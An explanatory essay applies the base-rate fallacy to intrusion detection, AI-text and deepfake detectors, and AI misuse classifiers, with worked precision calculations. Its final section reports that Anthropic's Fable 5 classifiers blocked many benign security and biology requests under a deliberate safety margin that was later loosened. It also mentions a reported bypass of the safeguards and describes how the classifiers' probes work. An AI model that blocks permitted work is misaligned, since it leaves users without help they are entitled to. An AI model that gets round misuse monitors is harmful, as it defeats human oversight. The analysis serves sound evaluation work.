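# The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection and what it means for detecting AI misuse

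## What did Axelsson show about alarms when attacks are rare?

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging how likely something is from one piece of evidence while ignoring how common it is. When an automated detector searches for something rare, even a small error rate, applied to a huge number of innocent cases, can produce more false alarms than there are real cases to find. Stefan Axelsson brought this problem into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). A longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in August 2000. The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for faked video, AI-written essays or attempts to misuse an AI model.

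Intrusion detection is the automated search for break-ins and abuse in computer and network logs. The culprits may be outsiders running ready-made attack scripts, thieves with a stolen password, or employees abusing their legitimate access. Axelsson distinguishes two strategies. Signature detection raises an alarm when activity matches an entry on a list of known bad behaviour, so it catches familiar attacks quickly but tends to miss new ones. Anomaly detection flags any departure from what is normal for a user or machine, which early systems learned for themselves. It can catch new attacks, but plenty of unusual behaviour is innocent, and a patient attacker can train the system to accept the attack as normal.

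### A positive test for a rare disease

Axelsson explains the fallacy with a medical test that comes back positive for 99% of people who have a disease and negative for 99% of people who do not. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

If a million people took the test, 100 of them would be ill, and 99 of those would test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 1% would also test positive, which is 9,999 people. Only 99 of the 10,098 positive results would be correct, so a patient who tests positive has just under a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson admits surprised him.

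The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all cases examined that are what the detector looks for, which is 1 in 10,000 in this example. The *detection rate* is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 99%. The *false-alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 1%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here about 1%. Axelsson calls precision the Bayesian detection rate, and doctors call it the positive predictive value.

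A laboratory can measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on people whose condition it already knows. Precision also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, the same test has a precision of 99%.

### From a million log records to a limit on false alarms

To apply this to computers, Axelsson imagines a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who probably has other duties. Such a site might produce 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. He assumes there are two attempted intrusions a day and, based on an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave, that each one affects ten records. So 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. He then groups the records into events of ten, which gives 100,000 events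 a day, two of them intrusions, and leaves the base rate unchanged.

Write $b$ for the base rate, $D$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times D}{b \times D + (1-b) \times F}$$

The numerator is the share of events that are intrusions and raise an alarm, and the denominator is that share plus the share of events that are innocent but still raise an alarm.

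If the detector catches every intrusion and flags one innocent event in 100,000, it raises two true alarms and an average of one false alarm a day. Precision is then two in three, which Axelsson rounds to 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 0.7, true alarms drop to an average of 1.4 a day, false alarms stay the same, and precision falls to 58%. If detection is perfect but the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the two true alarms arrive among about 100 false ones. Precision is then 2%, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of innocent events, because innocent events far outnumber intrusions.

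The same theorem has a second form that is easier to use in one's head. Axelsson credits the idea behind his approach to Robert Matthews, who had written on rain forecasts and earthquake prediction in the 1990s, and Matthews (2025) states the theorem in odds:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before the flag}$$

The *likelihood ratio* is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, $D/F$. A flag multiplies the odds of guilt by this ratio. At Axelsson's site, the odds before any flag are about 1 to 50,000. A detector with a detection rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 has a likelihood ratio of 70,000, so a flag raises the odds to 1.4 to 1, which is equivalent to the earlier 58%. The medical test has a likelihood ratio of only 99 and starts from odds of 1 to 9,999.

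A useful rule drops out of this. For half the flags to be right, the odds after a flag must be even, and for a rare target that happens when

$$F \approx b \times D$$

For at least half of all flags to be right, the false-alarm rate must be no higher than about the base rate times the detection rate. For Axelsson's site, with a detection rate of 0.7, that is 1.4 false alarms per 100,000 innocent events. For nine in ten flags to be right, the false-alarm rate must be nine times lower, around 1 in 640,000.

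### Why false alarms dominate, and why silence reassures

Axelsson concludes that what limits an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms, more than its ability to recognise attacks. The odds form shows why. Halving the false-alarm rate and doubling the detection rate have exactly the same effect on the likelihood ratio, but the detection rate can never exceed 1. A detector that already catches 70% of attacks can gain a factor of 1.4 at most by catching the rest. Its false-alarm rate can in principle fall by a factor of ten, or a thousand. At Axelsson's site, a detector that misses nine attacks in ten and flags one innocent event in a million has the same precision as a perfect detector that flags one in 100,000. (It would be a poor detector all the same, since it would miss nearly everything.)

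Many detectors produce a score and raise a flag when it exceeds a *threshold* chosen by the operator. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. A ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve shows this trade-off, with the detection rate on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. The curve can mislead when attacks are rare, because the only part that matters is the narrow region at the far left, where the false-alarm rate is very low. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) plots a detector whose ROC curve looks excellent but whose precision is too low for many security uses. Its example has one positive case for every 100 negative ones, so positives are far more common than in Axelsson's.

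An event that raises no alarm is almost certainly innocent, but this is almost entirely because attacks are rare. At Axelsson's site, any given event has a 99.998% chance of being innocent. If a detector with a detection rate of 0.7 raises no alarm, that chance rises to about 99.9994%. Axelsson describes this as the base-rate fallacy in reverse. A detector that never raised an alarm would still classify about 99.998% of events correctly. These probabilities also apply only to single events, and over a week the detector with the 0.7 detection rate misses about four intrusions.

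### How the detectors of the 1990s measured up

In the 2000 paper, Axelsson compares the few published tests with the requirement, a detection rate of 0.7 at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Where a study gave a range of results, Axelsson used the most favorable one.

Lincoln Labs ran the most ambitious of these tests for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The test measured how well several signature-based detectors found attacks planted in simulated traffic, which was modelled on that of a US Air Force base and a research institute. The best system came close to the requirement, while two others were at least ten times worse. Axelsson had reservations about even the best result. US export restrictions prevented him from seeing the data, and the testers did not name the systems. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that the designers had not seen. False-alarm rates did not get worse,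 but he suspected that this was because the harmless background traffic was the same in training and testing.

Warrender and colleagues had tested six methods on the requests that nine privileged Unix programs made to the operating system, mostly on machines in real use. Two of the methods, a rule learner called RIPPER and a hidden Markov model, came close to the requirement, and one setting almost met it. Helman and Liepins had tested two anomaly detectors, one of them supposedly close to the theoretical optimum, and both raised false alarms at least ten times too often.

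Axelsson found that anomaly detectors fell short of the standard by orders of magnitude. With the weaker systems overall, only between one in 10 and one in 1,000 alarms would have been correct. Some other detectors came close to the standard, though he left open whether they would do so in the field. The split between anomaly detectors and the rest is less clear than this suggests, because the methods in the Warrender study learned what normal behaviour looks like and flagged departures from it, which is close to Axelsson's own description of anomaly detection. He was more pessimistic in the 1999 version, which made no such comparison. He doubted that even detection by predefined rules could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the attacks. By 2000 he wrote that proving detectors cannot meet the standard would take as much work as proving they can.

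### What the argument assumes

Axelsson acknowledges that he estimated the base rate himself because figures on real intrusions were hard to get. He also acknowledges that he treated intrusion as a yes-or-no question, although there are many kinds of attack and some are much easier to spot than others.

He also concedes that his *unit of analysis*, meaning what counts as one case, is arbitrary. The choice greatly changes both the base rate and the false-alarm rate a detector needs. Suppose the detector judged each of 24 users once a day instead of judging 100,000 events, and the day's two intrusions ran through two different accounts. The base rate would be 1 in 12, and with a detection rate of 0.7, half the flags would be right at a false-alarm rate of about 6%. When judging events, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of 1.4 in 100,000 to do as well. Both rates produce 1.4 false alarms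 a day, so the daily count is a safer measure than the rate. Axelsson says much the same when he advises measuring false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect. A larger unit may still help by giving the detector more evidence for each decision.

Axelsson assumed that a security officer would stop paying attention once about half the alarms were false, and he thought even that estimate was generous. He based it on studies of operators in power stations, in paper mills and on ships, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. How many false alarms are tolerable also depends on how burdensome it is to act on one.

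### Later evidence from the field

Axelsson's central prediction has held up well. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) of the US Army Research Laboratory found that most published detectors that do not rely on signatures still flagged around one innocent case in 100, with rare exceptions near one in 1,000. Erbacher applied a false-positive rate of 0.37% to one campus's incoming traffic from 2011, about 120 million packets an hour, and estimated that it would produce some 442,700 false positives an hour and require roughly 37,000 analysts on every shift. The staffing estimate is this high largely because it assumes analysts review every flagged packet separately, and Erbacher acknowledges that counting by session would reduce the workload.

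*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes a detector for attackers' commands that misuse legitimate Windows programs. In testing, its precision and detection rate both averaged about 99%, and it caught all 83 malicious commands in a trial where Windows Defender caught eight. On a live stream of commands from client machines, it produced far more false positives than expected, which Stamp attributed to the base-rate fallacy. Stamp gives no counts, but the test scores may explain why. If malicious and benign commands were about equally common in the test data, those averages imply a false-alarm rate near 0.24%. At that rate, half the flags would be right only if about one live command in 400 were malicious.

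The best field measurement comes from the security team of a US supercomputing centre. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues traced the causes of 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022. Only 1,114 of them, about one in 13,000, came from successful attacks, and 1,101 of those came from a single break-in. Another 27% of the alerts came from real attacks that failed. Axelsson's scenario counts attempted intrusions, so by that definition precision was at least 27%. A further 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule matched what it was meant to match but the activity had a legitimate explanation, and the other 24% had no clear cause. The centre is one site with an unusually open network, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The team also found that network alerts had missed four of the 11 successful attacks since 2018.

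Security staff make the same distinction. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and the interviews suggest that most of these alarms are benign triggers and fewer are detector errors. One interviewee had a customer who sold drop-leaf tables, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The distinction matters little to Axelsson's argument, since someone still has to check the alarm in either case.

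*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) provides the kind of experiment Axelsson lacked. Volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, many of them recruited from security courses, each judged 50 simulated alarms. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. (The title uses "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false, one of several conflicting meanings Erbacher found in the literature.) The second group took about 40% longer but was not statistically significantly worse at spotting real attacks. The median precision of its decisions was 0.33, against 0.80 for the first group, but much of that drop is due to the base rate. People who wrongly escalated a fifth of the false alarms in either group would have a precision of about 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second, and the share of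 correct decisions was nearly identical, at 75% and 76%. The experiment therefore supports Axelsson on wasted time more than on lost vigilance, though a one-hour session could hardly test the effect of months of false alarms. The 2013 data breach at the retailer Target may illustrate that effect. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's new detection tool flagged the malware behind the breach, but the team to whom the alarm was escalated ignored it.

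Teams can reduce false alarms, but they risk missing attacks. Axelsson anticipated this trade-off when he warned that a more general signature catches more variants of an attack but also more innocent activity. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) confirms that rules matching a general characteristic add significantly to analysts' workload. The usual remedy is to add exclusions to a noisy rule. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026) followed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules, and found that maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force three years after being added. Of the exclusions that exempt a program by its file path, 64.1% can be exploited by an attacker who has no special privileges but chooses the right filename.

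## How far can a flag from a deepfake or AI-text detector be trusted?

Axelsson's argument depends on attacks being rare, but AI-written text and deepfakes (video, images or speech that AI has fabricated or altered) are not always rare. AI may have written hardly any of the essays in one class and most of those in another.

### One detector, two classes

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, the detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is about 16%. If AI wrote half of the essays, it flags 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones, and precision rises to 95%. In both cases the likelihood ratio is 19, meaning an AI essay is 19 times as likely to be flagged as a human one, so half the flags are correct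 when one essay in 20 is AI-written.

The base rate changes what a teacher can conclude from a flag, but a student who writes without AI has a 5% chance of being flagged in either class.

### Why "98% AI" is not a 98% chance

Many detectors report a percentage. A teacher who sees "98% AI-generated" will probably read it as a 98% chance that AI wrote the essay. Schnell points out that the figure may instead be, for example, the share of sentences that look AI-written, a rank within some reference collection, or a model score rescaled to look like a probability.

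Even a calibrated score is a correct probability only at the base rate used to calibrate it. Suppose a developer calibrated a detector on a collection that was half AI-written, and 98% of the texts scoring 98% really were AI-written. The odds before the test were even, so the odds of 49 to 1 come entirely from the text. In a class where AI wrote 1% of the essays, the same score gives odds of 49 to 99, or a 33% chance that the essay is AI-written. At a base rate of 10%, the chance is 84%. Half-and-half collections are common in research. For example, *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of 150 human texts, each paired with an AI continuation of its opening.

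There is also a limit that no detector can beat. Schnell considers an ideal detector that knows exactly how likely a human ($P_H$) and an AI ($P_A$) are to produce any given text. If both sources are equally likely beforehand, its average error cannot be lower than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_H, P_A)\right]$$

Here TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if AI produces each text as often as humans do, and 1 if no text could come from both. Some error is unavoidable as long as both could have written the same essay. A longer essay may contain more evidence, which can lower this minimum error.

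### What essays from before ChatGPT show

To measure a detector's false-alarm rate, researchers need text they know humans wrote. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used applications to a public policy master's program in the United States. They ran the essays from 7,462 applications, submitted from 2020 to 2025, through two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. Each application had at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so the researchers treated every flag from 2020 to 2022 as a false alarm.

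Both detectors can label an essay as human, AI or "mixed", and GPTZero also gives a confidence level. In the table, an applicant counts as flagged if at least one of their essays was flagged. The false-alarm rates shown are the lowest and highest of the three early years.

| What counts as a flag | False alarms per essay | False alarms per applicant | Applicants flagged in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
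| GPTZero: AI, high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% | 56.1% |
| GPTZero: AI or mixed, any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% | 75.6% |
| Pangram: AI | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% | 45.9% |
| Pangram: AI or mixed | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% | 63.0% |

Counting "mixed" labels as flags multiplies Pangram's false alarms per applicant by roughly 20 to 30. The false-alarm rate is also higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant has several chances to be flagged. In 2022, Pangram labelled 2.8% of essays as AI or mixed, but 11.9% of applicants had at least one such essay. If each applicant's five essays carried independent risks, about 13% of applicants would be flagged. This is close to the observed rate, so most of these false alarms were probably spread across many people rather than concentrated on a few whose writing style tends to trigger the detector.

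Under the researchers' assumption, every flag in 2021 was wrong, but by 2025 nearly all flags were probably right. GPTZero's stricter rule had an average false-alarm rate of 0.8% per applicant in the early years. If that rate still held in 2025, GPTZero would flag 561 of every 1,000 applicants and at most about four of those would be innocent, a precision above 99%. If Pangram's "mixed" labels also counted as flags, and its false-alarm rate were as high as in 2022, up to 50 of its 630 flags would be wrong, and precision could be as low as 92%. Both estimates assume that people who avoid AI still write as applicants did before 2023, which can't be confirmed from these files.

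So Axelsson's assumption that the target is rare does not hold for these applicants, even though the program prohibited AI writing. His point that the absence of an alarm is reassuring also fails when AI writing is common and the detector misses much of it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram, which the AI conference NeurIPS used in 2026 to screen position papers. Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts (0.02%) but missed about four in five abstracts rewritten by one AI model, Muse-Glimmer. If that model had rewritten half of all abstracts, an abstract that Pangram did not flag would still have a 44% chance of being a rewrite.

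Honest writers are still at risk when no detector is used. The admissions office did not screen essays with one, but its staff suspected some of being AI-written. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, about half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. When an officer thought an essay was probably AI-written, GPTZero also classified it that way 68% of the time. That implies a likelihood ratio of only about two, yet the officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality.

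### Other tests, and the problem of light edits

The best commercial detectors also raise few false alarms on other human text. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three of them on 495 passages written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, although a sample of that size cannot rule out a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%), as The Decoder reports. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that general-purpose AI models can also detect AI text, with near-zero false-alarm rates on 9,687 human documents.

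Free detectors are much less consistent. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent between 2018 and 2022 to an editing firm where one of the authors works. False-alarm rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Binoculars flagged almost nothing, while four detectors that rely on simple statistics about word choice flagged nearly everything. Part of the spread comes from the threshold, which the researchers set at 0.5 for every detector after putting the scores on a common scale. Human editing raised one detector's false-alarm rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

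The lowest false-alarm rates apply to text written without AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports no false alarms from Pangram or GPTZero on scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI had lightly refined the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Those flags are correct if a university bans all AI help, but false if it allows help with wording and bans only AI-written work.

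The same study found that Pangram flagged 2.1% of chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025. These flag rates are shares of all the abstracts, human-written and AI-generated together. They could differ because theologians use AI more or because the detector makes more mistakes on theology, and we can't distinguish these explanations from flag rates alone.

### Do some writers face more false alarms?

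The best-known evidence of bias is from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. As Schnell recounts, the average false-alarm rate was 61.3%, compared with 5.1% for essays by American eighth-graders, and 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector. Liang's team traced much of the gap to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. AI text tends to have low perplexity, and so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native essays, the false-alarm rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI writing.

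Those detectors are now out of date, and newer results are mostly more reassuring. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a different false-alarm rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English-language test. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) tested three kinds of detector on Czech text and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. In Czech, grammatical errors raised perplexity more than a limited vocabulary lowered it. Genre affected their simplest detector far more than whether the writer was a native speaker. That detector, trained mainly on news and magazines, flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT, compared with 8.7% of non-native essays and 6.2% of essays by native schoolchildren. The difference between the two groups of essays was not statistically significant. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays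 in Writing Assessment* (2026) also concludes that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native English speakers.

Some free detectors still appear to be less accurate for English learners. In *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), one detector seems to recognise 77% of English learners' essays as human and 85% of other students' essays, although the paper does not define its measures clearly. There is little evidence about autistic writers. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), a detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts from autism forums and 1.5% from general forums. However, OpenAI released that detector in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, which is now obsolete.

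A detector can have the same false-alarm rate in two groups and still have a larger share of wrong flags in one of them. In 2025 GPTZero flagged 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. If the false-alarm rate were 0.8% in both groups, up to one in 80 flags would be wrong among domestic applicants, compared with up to one in 280 among international applicants. An honest applicant would face the same risk of being flagged in either group.

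### False accusations of students

Small error rates add up across a university. Many universities use Turnitin, which reports a false-alarm rate of 0.51% per document, according to its competitor Pangram in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. At that rate, if students wrote 100,000 papers a year without AI, Turnitin would flag about 500 of them. Pangram gives its own rate as 0.004%, or four false flags in the same 100,000 papers. At Turnitin's rate, a student who submits 40 papers over a degree would have about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the risks were independent.

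A flag on a single sentence is even weaker evidence. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin put its false-alarm rate for sentences at 4%. At that rate, a 50-sentence essay written without AI would have two flagged sentences on average.

It is hard to say how many students have been wrongly accused because of a detector. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The 10% figure is self-reported and does not separate accusations based on software from those based on a teacher's hunch.

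A flag also does not prove misconduct. As Schnell explains, a text may resemble AI writing without coming from an AI, and a student may have used AI in a way the rules allow. Even when a detector's precision is high, a flagged student who wrote the essay alone cannot prove it from the finished text. Drafts, notes or a conversation about the argument can provide additional evidence.

### Deepfakes in test sets and in the real world

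Researchers often test deepfake detectors on datasets where fakes are far more common than they are likely to be in ordinary use. Layton, Tucker and colleagues (2024) surveyed these datasets in *SoK* and found that fakes made up 97% of ASVspoof 2021, a leading speech test set. Datasets for testing intrusion detectors, by contrast, usually contain few attacks. No study had established what share of online media is fake.

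*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) proposed a weighted precision that accounts for real videos being much more common outside the test set. Balanced tests are still used, and *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), a study of how well people spot deepfake videos, acknowledges that its balanced sets do not reflect real-world prevalence.

Layton and colleagues show the effect of a low base rate with a call centre that receives 4,400 calls a month. They assume one call in 1,074 is a deepfake, a rate derived from call-centre fraud figures, so about four calls a month are fake. The detector with the best reported results catches 99.9% of fakes but also flags 26.9% of real calls. It would find all four fakes and raise about 1,182 false alarms, so only 0.34% of its flags would be correct. On the ASVspoof test set, where 97% of the clips are fake, about 99% of flags would be correct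 at the same error rates.

A different threshold would help, but not enough. If the detector were set to wrongly flag 4.14% of real calls and miss 4.14% of fakes, it would raise about 182 false alarms a month, and around 2% of its flags would be right. An older, simpler detector would flag only about 387 real calls, but it would miss half the fakes.

The next table applies two detectors to three settings. The share of fakes in each setting is an assumption, because good measurements are lacking. The stronger detector catches 90% of fake images and flags 0.1% of real ones, figures that Layton and colleagues take from a published benchmark. The weaker one classifies 82% of fakes and 82% of real items correctly. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* reports 82% overall accuracy for the best commercial detector on a harder test, and applying that rate equally to fakes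 and real items is also an assumption.

| Setting | Assumed share of fakes | Precision, stronger detector | Precision, weaker detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uploads to a platform | 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 0.05% |
| Bank identity checks | 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Clips sent to fact-checkers | 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 82% |

Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) built the harder test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, from media that circulated in 2024 because they considered academic test sets outdated and unrepresentative of real deepfakes. Three open-source models adapted to the new data reached only 61% to 69% accuracy. The material came from social media and deepfake detection platforms, so people had probably already suspected many of the clips, as with clips sent to fact-checkers. If a platform ran the weaker detector on every upload, only about one flag in 2,200 would be correct.

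## How many flags from AI misuse classifiers are false?

A misuse classifier automatically screens requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for harmful use. A flag may block the answer, redirect the request to a less capable model or send the conversation to a human reviewer. Requests for help with a biological weapon are presumably far rarer than AI-written essays, so the base-rate problem is closer to the one Axelsson described in intrusion detection than to the one a teacher faces when checking essays for AI writing.

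Outsiders usually can't work out the precision of these systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly publishes flag rates for its live traffic, which count harmful and harmless cases together. Calculating precision from a flag rate requires the base rate, which nobody knows. If one exchange in a million were harmful, a random sample of 100,000 exchanges would contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time. Counting harmful exchanges only among those flagged would leave out the ones the classifier missed. A company could estimate precision directly by having people read a few hundred flagged exchanges, but the text alone often doesn't show whether a request is harmful.

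### A ceiling on precision

A flag rate does at least limit how high precision can be. With $b$ for the base rate, $D$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate, as before, the flag rate is

$$R = b \times D + (1-b) \times F$$

Since $D$ cannot be more than 1,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times D}{R} \leq \frac{b}{R}$$

In other words, the number of correct flags can't exceed the number of real cases.

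Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after the "constitution", a written set of rules about what to block and what to allow, which Anthropic uses to generate their training data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 version refused 0.38% of production traffic. The paper also describes its successor, which flagged 0.05% of production traffic when run in "shadow", meaning that it raised flags without acting on them.

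The next table gives the highest possible precision at each flag rate. The base rates are assumptions.

| Assumed share of harmful exchanges | Ceiling at a 0.38% flag rate | Ceiling at a 0.05% flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 flag in 3,800 | 1 flag in 500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 flag in 380 | 1 flag in 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 flag in 38 | 1 flag in 5 |

If one exchange in a million were harmful, a million exchanges would produce 500 flags under the new system, and at least 499 of them would be false. For half the flags to be right, at least one exchange in 4,000 would have to be harmful.

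The same flag rate is reassuring for the average innocent user. When harmful exchanges are rare, the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, so at most about one innocent exchange in 2,000 gets flagged. The risk probably isn't spread evenly, though, since a weapons classifier will flag a microbiology student more often than someone planning a holiday.

An increase in missed misuse is probably not the main reason the flag rate fell. People paid to break the new system spent more than 1,700 hours trying, and none found a single method that got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is evidence about determined attackers, not a detection rate, but it suggests that most of the flags that disappeared were false.

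### Screening in two stages

The new system works in two stages, mainly to save money. A cheap first stage screens all traffic, and a more expensive second stage processes only what the first one flags. The first stage can have many false alarms because it escalates the exchanges it flags rather than refusing them.

In an earlier version of this design, the first stage passed about 10% of traffic to the second. If the first stage misses almost no harmful exchanges, they are nearly ten times as common in the traffic it passes on as in traffic overall. A base rate of one in a million becomes almost one in 100,000 before the second stage's better classifier runs.

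The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the AI model computes internally while it writes its answer. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already produced those numbers. The second stage combines a probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers seem to pick up different signals, so combining them can work better than using either alone. The system uses about a fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier applied to every exchange.

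### The case of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had made generally available. The model's classifiers covered much more than weapons, screening for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. A flagged request went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*.

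At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some would be on harmless requests. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many exchanges. If a session had 20 exchanges, each equally and independently likely to be flagged, a 5% flag rate per session would mean about 0.26% per exchange. The launch figure is also an average across all users. Most requests related to biology or chemistry fell back, so a biologist could expect fallbacks far more often than a novelist.

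Security professionals noticed the difference immediately. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* found that researchers' public reports appeared to confirm that the model was blocking benign security tasks. One practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief called the 5% a "false-positive rate" and had seen a much higher rate of blocks on legitimate security prompts. The 5% is a reasonable approximation of the false-positive rate for the average user, since nearly all sessions are presumably innocent, but it is the wrong number for someone whose prompts are all about security.

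Anthropic had set the classifiers this way on purpose. In late June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company blocks some requests it knows are probably benign. This "safety margin" is in effect a low threshold for blocking, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could release the model's other abilities sooner.

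The cybersecurity classifier became even stricter. The US government applied export controls to Fable 5 on June 12, after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. It also reported that much weaker models could find the same software flaws.

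In biology, by contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) announced an update that cut fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now go through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, which is now the newer Claude Opus 5.

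This update allows a rough estimate of the old classifier's precision at launch. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. If it catches everything the old one was right to catch, at most about 15% of the old biology fallbacks were on content Anthropic still wants to block. Actual attempts to cause harm must have been a far smaller share, because the remaining 15% includes ordinary drug research.

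Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on biology and medical questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The biology figure probably reflects the August improvement rather than a new one, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the model's biological safeguards as the same ones deployed with Fable 5. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive cybersecurity coding than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5.

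Part of the cybersecurity improvement comes from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need to do. Flagging a request that was correctly flagged before can therefore become an error, or the request can stop being flagged, without the classifier getting any better at telling requests apart. Anthropic also used an AI model to label which sessions in its test were purely defensive, so the results depend partly on those labels.

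Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells people who do routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates. The classifiers also check files, web search results and anything else the model reads, so text that a user never wrote can trigger a flag. When a classifier blocks a request before the model has produced any output, Anthropic charges for the request only if the classifier is the one for biology or distillation. It notes that false-positive rates are lowest in these two categories and a third, the development of advanced language models. A biologist whose request is wrongly flagged may therefore pay for both the blocked request and the answer from Opus.

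In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhang, Xia and colleagues have Claude assess each conversation right after it responds, giving the type of harm and a priority for human review. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

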